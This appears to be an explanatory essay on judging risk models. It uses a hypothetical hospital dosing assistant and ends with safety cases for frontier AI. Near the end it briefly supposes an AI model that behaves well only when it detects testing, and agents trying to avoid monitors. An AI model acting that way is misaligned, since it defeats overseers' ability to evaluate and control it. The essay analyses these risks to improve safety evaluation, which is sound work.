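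He did examine his beliefs about AI more closely, and he thinks his views on AI safety improved somewhat, but not enough to make the experience worthwhile. He also warns against generalising from his case. He had a history of obsessive rumination and other difficulties at the time, and he had always been good at acting on beliefs that he didn't feel, so he had little to gain. Carlsmith replied that how to handle such feelings in practice is a separate question from what people can learn from them, and that both matter.

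Another reader knew of several people whose mental health had suffered in the same way. In November 2026 a Mother Jones headline called the AI safety community "increasingly freaked out". These accounts of individuals and of a mood can't show how many people in the field are unwell or whether the work made them so. People who are already anxious may be drawn to the subject, and those it harms most may leave. A survey would have to follow people from before they started the work and include those who quit.

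The student's case undermines the assumption that feeling a danger makes someone better at preventing it. The hospital's analyst can recommend a second pharmacist without lying awake over each missed error, and being rested may help her argue for it.

### What detachment protects, and what it can miss

Detachment also protects people other than the analyst. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that feeling another person's suffering is a poor guide to helping, because people feel it for whoever is near, appealing or easy to picture. He cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about a girl on a waiting list for treatment. Participants asked to imagine her feelings were much more likely to move her ahead of children with a stronger claim. Moche and colleagues list similar problems from other research. For example, people respond more readily to sudden crises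 than to worse chronic ones, and help attractive victims over needier ones.

The hospital's managers could make this mistake after a death. Suppose a child dies from a wrong dose and they switch off the assistant that night. If the doctors' handwritten orders contain more errors than the assistant's drafts did, more patients will be harmed, but none of them will get as much of the managers' attention as the child did. An analyst who kept some distance could ask for the error rate of handwritten orders before the managers decided.

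The philosopher Sabine Roeser holds that feelings such as sympathy and indignation can draw attention to moral features of a risk, including whether people have agreed to it, who bears it and who benefits. Suppose two plans would each reduce the escaped errors from four a day to two. Under the first, the remaining errors could affect anyone, but under the second, nearly all of them would fall on patients who don't speak the doctors' language and can't question a dose. Many people would feel indignant about the second plan, and their indignation would draw attention to who bears the risk, which the total leaves out.

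Indignation can be misplaced too, and Roeser accepts that people need to examine their emotions. The analyst can start by identifying what the indignation is about. If it concerns unequal risk, she can add that to the list of losses and count errors by group. Bloom's warning applies mainly to choosing a remedy based on the strongest feeling, so she can still use a feeling to notice a missing loss and then compare the remedies coolly.

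### Practices, and which ones researchers have tested

The simplest precaution is to write down a gut estimate before building the model. Once the analyst has calculated that four drafts in 1,000 lead to a wrong dose, she can't recover what she would have guessed. Vul and Pashler showed in 2008 that the average of two guesses by the same person on factual questions was more accurate than either guess alone, and that the benefit was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart. Their questions had known answers, so the result supports keeping two separate estimates but doesn't show that this improves forecasts of catastrophe.

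Intuition may also be worth consulting after the analysis. The Israeli army once asked Daniel Kahneman to replace the interviews it used to assign new recruits, which barely predicted how well they would do. He had interviewers score six traits separately, then close their eyes and give an overall impression. He reported that the impression predicted performance about as well as the sum of the six scores, and that both did much better than the old interviews. The hospital's analyst could therefore record one estimate before she starts and another after working through every step. She should investigate any large gap between the two, or between either one and the model's estimate.

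In a *premortem*, a technique from Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. This gives people permission to voice a vague worry. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested it in 2010 and found that it lowered people's confidence in a plan more than ordinary criticism did. Lower confidence is useful when people are overconfident, but the test didn't show that the plans got better.

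Carlsmith's check on future beliefs is backed by a proof, but the proof doesn't establish that people who use the check forecast more accurately. The analyst can still apply it in a minute by imagining the worst report she could plausibly receive next year, asking what she would then believe, and comparing that with her current estimate.

Cohn's observations, rather than an experiment, support checking what the model counts and keeping a patient's case beside the totals. Doing both takes little effort and would have caught the vitamin errors.

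The advice on distress comes from personal experience. The student suggests that people who can act on a belief without feeling it, and who are prone to rumination, should not try to feel it. An employer who asks analysts to imagine catastrophes vividly should therefore let them decline without giving a reason.

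## Judging whether a finished model deserves trust

The hospital analyst's model estimates that four in 1,000 orders have a wrong dose. A senior doctor with twenty years on the wards thinks the assistant is fine. To decide which to trust, the managers can look at how models and experts have compared elsewhere, and the analyst can test her model.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions, such as how well a student would do, with those of statistical formulas using the same information. The formulas usually did at least as well. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 such studies on human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis,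 and experts did so in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

Even crude formulas can win. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared predictions of how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. The admissions committee's own scores had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings. A formula that gave equal weight to a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college reached 0.48. (The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, because its scoring scale kept changing.)

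Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did. A formula that imitates an expert's past decisions also tends to beat the expert, probably because it applies her policy consistently.

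This suggests that experienced staff should choose the hospital model's boxes and arrows but use arithmetic to combine the numbers. But a person sometimes knows something that the formula leaves out. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts a professor will go to the cinema tonight, when he has just broken his leg. Similarly, if a pharmacist has seen that a patient is wasting away, the managers should want her to overrule the model.

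### When breaking up an estimate makes it worse

Experiments have also tested splitting a hard question into easier ones, with mixed results. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities. Some estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated several parts and multiplied them. The table shows, for six of the ten quantities, how many times too high or too low a typical answer was.

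| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat the world grows in a year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in one year | 10 | 20 |
| Immigrants from Argentina to the US in a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six quantities that ran into the millions and worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but the estimate of immigrants worsened by too much for chance to explain.

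MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for success: the whole has to be hard to estimate, the parts have to be easier, and the errors in the parts should not be in the same direction. If two parts are each 20 per cent too high, their product is 44 per cent too high. The question about immigrants did not meet the second condition, because people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total. MacGregor and Armstrong therefore advise first checking how uncertain people are about the whole, for instance by comparing their direct estimates, and estimating it directly if those estimates broadly agree.

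Joseph Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI catastrophe clearly meets only the first condition, because his reviewers disagreed widely about individual steps and each tended to give high estimates for all of them or low estimates for all of them. The experiments concerned quantities rather than probabilities, so they justify caution about his estimate but do not measure its error. The hospital's chain deserves more trust because its staff can count wrong drafts and missed errors separately.

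### Events without precedent

Researchers could compare formulas with experts because they had many outcomes to check both against. According to Dawes, a formula with statistically fitted weights may need 15 or 20 past cases for every variable before it beats one with equal weights, but there are no past cases of a catastrophic loss of control over AI.

Dawes considered outcomes that nobody can measure, such as how fulfilled a student will be in her profession twenty years later. He argued that someone who knows which factors matter, and in which direction, can still add them up with equal weights. An AI company could rank its uses of AI agents this way, scoring each on signs of drift such as old exceptions to permissions and slow responses to alerts. This would at least treat every case alike. But the total would not be a probability, and nobody could check the ranking without outcomes.

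The method also requires each factor to push in the same direction whatever the other factors are doing, which may not hold in a system with feedback. For example, if the hospital's pharmacist sends back more orders, the drafts may have got worse or her checks may have got better.

So the research supports using a model for the parts of a problem that repeat, such as how often wrong doses get past the pharmacist. It gives much weaker support to forecasts of something new, and it offers little evidence about diagrams and scenarios, which don't combine numbers. For forecasts, diagrams and scenarios of this kind, the analyst has to rely more on testing the particular model, and five tests are worth running in order.

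### Change the structure as well as the numbers

Most analysts know to vary their numbers and check whether the conclusion still holds. Some widely used methods fail this basic test. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team usually scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiplies the scores to decide which failure to deal with first. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that scores of 3, 8 and 8 tie with scores of 8, 3 and 8, at 192. If the team raises each severity score by one point, the first failure scores 256 and the second 216, so they no longer tie. The multiplication also treats a severity of 8 as twice a severity of 4, though nothing in the scale justifies this.

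Varying the numbers still leaves the structure untouched, and the structure may matter more, as critics of the *AI 2027* forecast showed by fitting curves of different shapes to the same data. Suppose the hospital's analyst has two explanations for the four wrong doses in 1,000 orders. Either the pharmacist has too little time, or the doses come from old weights that her screen wouldn't reveal however long she looked. (These numbers are invented, like all the hospital's others.)

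| Why she misses the errors | Wrong doses per 1,000 now | With a second pharmacist | With the date of the weight on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| No date on the screen | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Both models fit the present equally well, but they support different purchases. If the analyst built only the first, she could raise or lower all three probabilities in her chain by up to a quarter and get anything from 1.7 to 7.8 wrong doses, but none of those results would give her a reason to change the screen.

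### Remove a component

Next, the analyst deletes one part of the model at a time. Her chain starts with 40 wrong drafts in 1,000. The doctor misses 20 of them, and the pharmacist misses 20 per cent of those. If the analyst deletes the doctor and changes nothing else, the pharmacist misses 20 per cent of 40, and eight wrong doses get through instead of four.

That answer is probably too high, because the 20 per cent applies only to errors that a doctor has already missed. The pharmacist might miss only one of the 20 easier errors that the doctor would have caught, for a total of five. Deleting the doctor shows that the pharmacist's miss rate depends on him, so the analyst can't use the chain to predict what would happen if doctors approved drafts without reading them, at least not without first measuring the pharmacist's miss rate on the easier errors.

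If deleting a component doesn't change a model's result, either the component is useless or the model leaves out what it does. The analyst's chain omits the ward nurse, so removing the nurse wouldn't change its result. But the pharmacist needs a nurse to answer phone calls about doubtful doses.

### Run a backcast

In a *backcast*, the analyst runs a forecasting model on past dates and compares its output with what happened. This can expose plain mistakes, such as the coding error a critic found by running the *AI 2027* timelines model backwards.

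A hazard analysis produces a list instead of a forecast, but people can compare the list with past incidents. Shebl and colleagues did this in two English teaching hospitals. In 2009 a team of staff at each hospital had used FMEA to list what could go wrong with two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then searched three years of the hospitals' incident reports and found 22 within the scope of the exercise. The teams had listed the type of problem involved in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had thought of.

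The researchers also sent the results to colleagues who had not taken part. Only three replied, but one of them pointed out more gaps, including a failure to record the patient's weight.

Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and staff don't report everything, so the true share of problems the teams anticipated could be higher or lower than 13 in 22. Under-reporting may also explain why the teams expected most failures at least monthly, while the people who reported similar incidents expected them about once a year. It can't explain the omitted doses, because those were in the reports. The hospital's analyst could run the same check in a day or two with last year's incident reports, as long as she finishes her list before reading them.

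A forecasting model also needs to be tested on years that weren't used to set its numbers, because a good fit to the same years proves little. The same problem arose with Dawes's students. When statisticians chose the best weights using some of the students and tested them on others, the correlation was 0.38, below the 0.48 from equal weights, because the fitted weights partly reflected chance patterns in the first group.

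### Have a second analyst build it again

Carlucci and colleagues thought other analysts using the same sources would plausibly find different hazards, and called their own results "one defensible application" of each method. They did not measure how large the differences would be.

The two hospital teams divided the use of the antibiotics into the same five major steps, and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams also scored the failures so differently that they would have fixed different ones first.

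The overlap allows a rough estimate of what both teams missed, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. If the two lists were independent samples from the same set of failures, the second team would find the same share of the first team's 50 as it found of the whole set. It found 17 of the 50, or 34 per cent, so the whole set would contain about

50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147 failures.

The teams found 83 different failures between them, which leaves about 64 that neither found. The true number could well be higher, because some failures are obvious and both teams will list those. It could be lower if the teams described the same failure in different words.

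Even the same analyst may get different results when she repeats an analysis. Researchers had people repeat their own analyses with STPA and two related methods, and found weak to moderate reliability. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individual analysts performed poorly with another method in this family, but that pooling everyone's analyses made the results significantly more valid. Experts also judged that some of the supposed false alarms might be real risks.

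The second analyst therefore has to start from the same documents and people, not from the first analyst's diagram, because Fischhoff and colleagues showed that people easily overlook what somebody else's fault tree leaves out. Once both models are finished, the two analysts can merge their lists and argue about the differences. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a European project that did this on a larger scale in the chemical industry, with seven teams separately analysing the risks of the same ammonia store. An AI company could commission two teams for a fraction of the cost of training a model.

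Two analysts with the same education and employer may still miss the same things, so the hospital would learn more from a nurse and an engineer than from two engineers.

### Write the prediction down first

The last test is the hardest to pass by luck. The analyst uses the model to predict something that hasn't happened yet, and writes down beforehand what result would count against the model.

The hospital's managers decide to hire a second pharmacist. If lack of time explains the errors, the rate of wrong doses should fall from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent. If the missing date explains them, the rate should stay where it is. The analyst needs enough orders to tell these apart. The usual formula for the number in each period, before and after the change, is

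*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.002 × 0.998) / (0.004 − 0.002)² ≈ 11,700.

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent if nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent *power*, so it will detect a real halving four times out of five. She needs about 12,000 orders in each period, or a month's work at 400 a day. She should then find about 48 wrong doses in the first month and 24 in the second. With only a week of orders in each period, she would expect 11 and six, and chance could easily produce that gap.

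Auditing these 12,000 orders at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours. The auditors must also get each patient's current weight from the ward, because if they start from the weight on the order, they will miss the same errors as the pharmacist. The hospital could save work by auditing only a few high-risk drugs. If 2 per cent of orders for those drugs have wrong doses and the analyst expects that to fall to 1 per cent, she needs about 2,300 orders in each period, but she will learn nothing about the other drugs.

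If she writes down her prediction, she can't explain away whatever happens. Otherwise, she could blame an unchanged error rate on the new pharmacist still learning the job. She might be right, but then she should have specified that the second month would start after the training. The test still has a one in five chance of missing a real halving of the error rate, and a vendor's update between the two months could also change the rate. To guard against the effect of an update, she can give the extra pharmacist to half the wards first and compare them with the rest.

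Predictions about ordinary events can test parts of a model even when nobody wants to observe its final outcome. Before an AI company doubles its number of coding agents, for example, an analyst could predict how many alerts will still be waiting for review after a day. A correct prediction would support her account of the monitoring, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether the company could stop an agent trying to avoid the monitors.

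### The argument that a system is safe

Someone eventually has to use the analysis to decide whether to go ahead. In many industries, the developer or operator writes a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers now also write them for railways, aircraft and medical software.

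A simple case for the hospital might claim that the assistant is safe enough for 400 orders a day. That claim would rest on others, such as "doctors notice when a weight is missing" and "pharmacists catch most of the remaining errors", each with an explanation of why the evidence supports it. The writer also has to state the case's limits. For example, a case for adult wards would not cover children.

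A safety case can create unwarranted confidence. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The fleet had a safety case, finished only the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the actual one had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for thirty years. BAE Systems, the contractor that did most of the work, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified.

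The safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for the wider problem of safety work that reassures people although it could not have revealed a danger. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017) draws on past accidents and everyday practice, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Suppose the hospital managers' safety case relies on the recorded error rate, which fell as they added orders. Better drafts would lower the recorded rate, but so would hastier checking. Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. The fall is about equally likely whether or not the system is safe, so it should not make the managers more confident. They could have noticed this before collecting the figures by asking what result would have made them reduce the number of orders.

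### Safety cases for AI

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI has grown quickly since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic, and its researchers have sketched arguments that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, or that its developer could keep it under control. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases take their name from other industries but too little of the method. Engineers in those industries start a safety case when they start the design and revise it until the system goes out of service. Most AI safety cases are instead made once a model exists, and rest on tests that found nothing too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that in aviation, an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout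 its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. They warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made.

The problem is worse if a model can detect when it is being tested. A dangerous model that behaved well only when observed would pass the same tests as a safe one, so a clean result would be blind in Rae and Alexander's sense. Evidence about how the developer trained the model could help tell the two apart, but a case that starts at deployment tends to leave it out.

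Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That is a fair description of the ideal, but the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case assumed their conclusion even though their industry had long experience of the method.

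One proposed remedy is a *risk case*, in which someone argues that the system is dangerous, and which reviewers read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, partly because the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and partly because their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Neither reason shows that using both would fail. Paying somebody to argue that a system is dangerous seems a sensible precaution in an organisation that already believes it is safe.

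The best defence of safety cases is that other people can criticise a written argument. Feakins and colleagues do this themselves when they point out that, in one published sketch, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. Haddon-Cave could show which hazards the Nimrod's engineers had left open because the engineers had written them down. But he was reading after 14 people had died, so the defence holds only if a critic sees the document in time and has the power to delay the decision.

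The senior doctor's opinion that the hospital's assistant is fine gives a critic no reasoning to examine. If the managers show their safety case to the patients' group, someone there can point to the line about the recorded error rate and object that it leaves out errors nobody caught.
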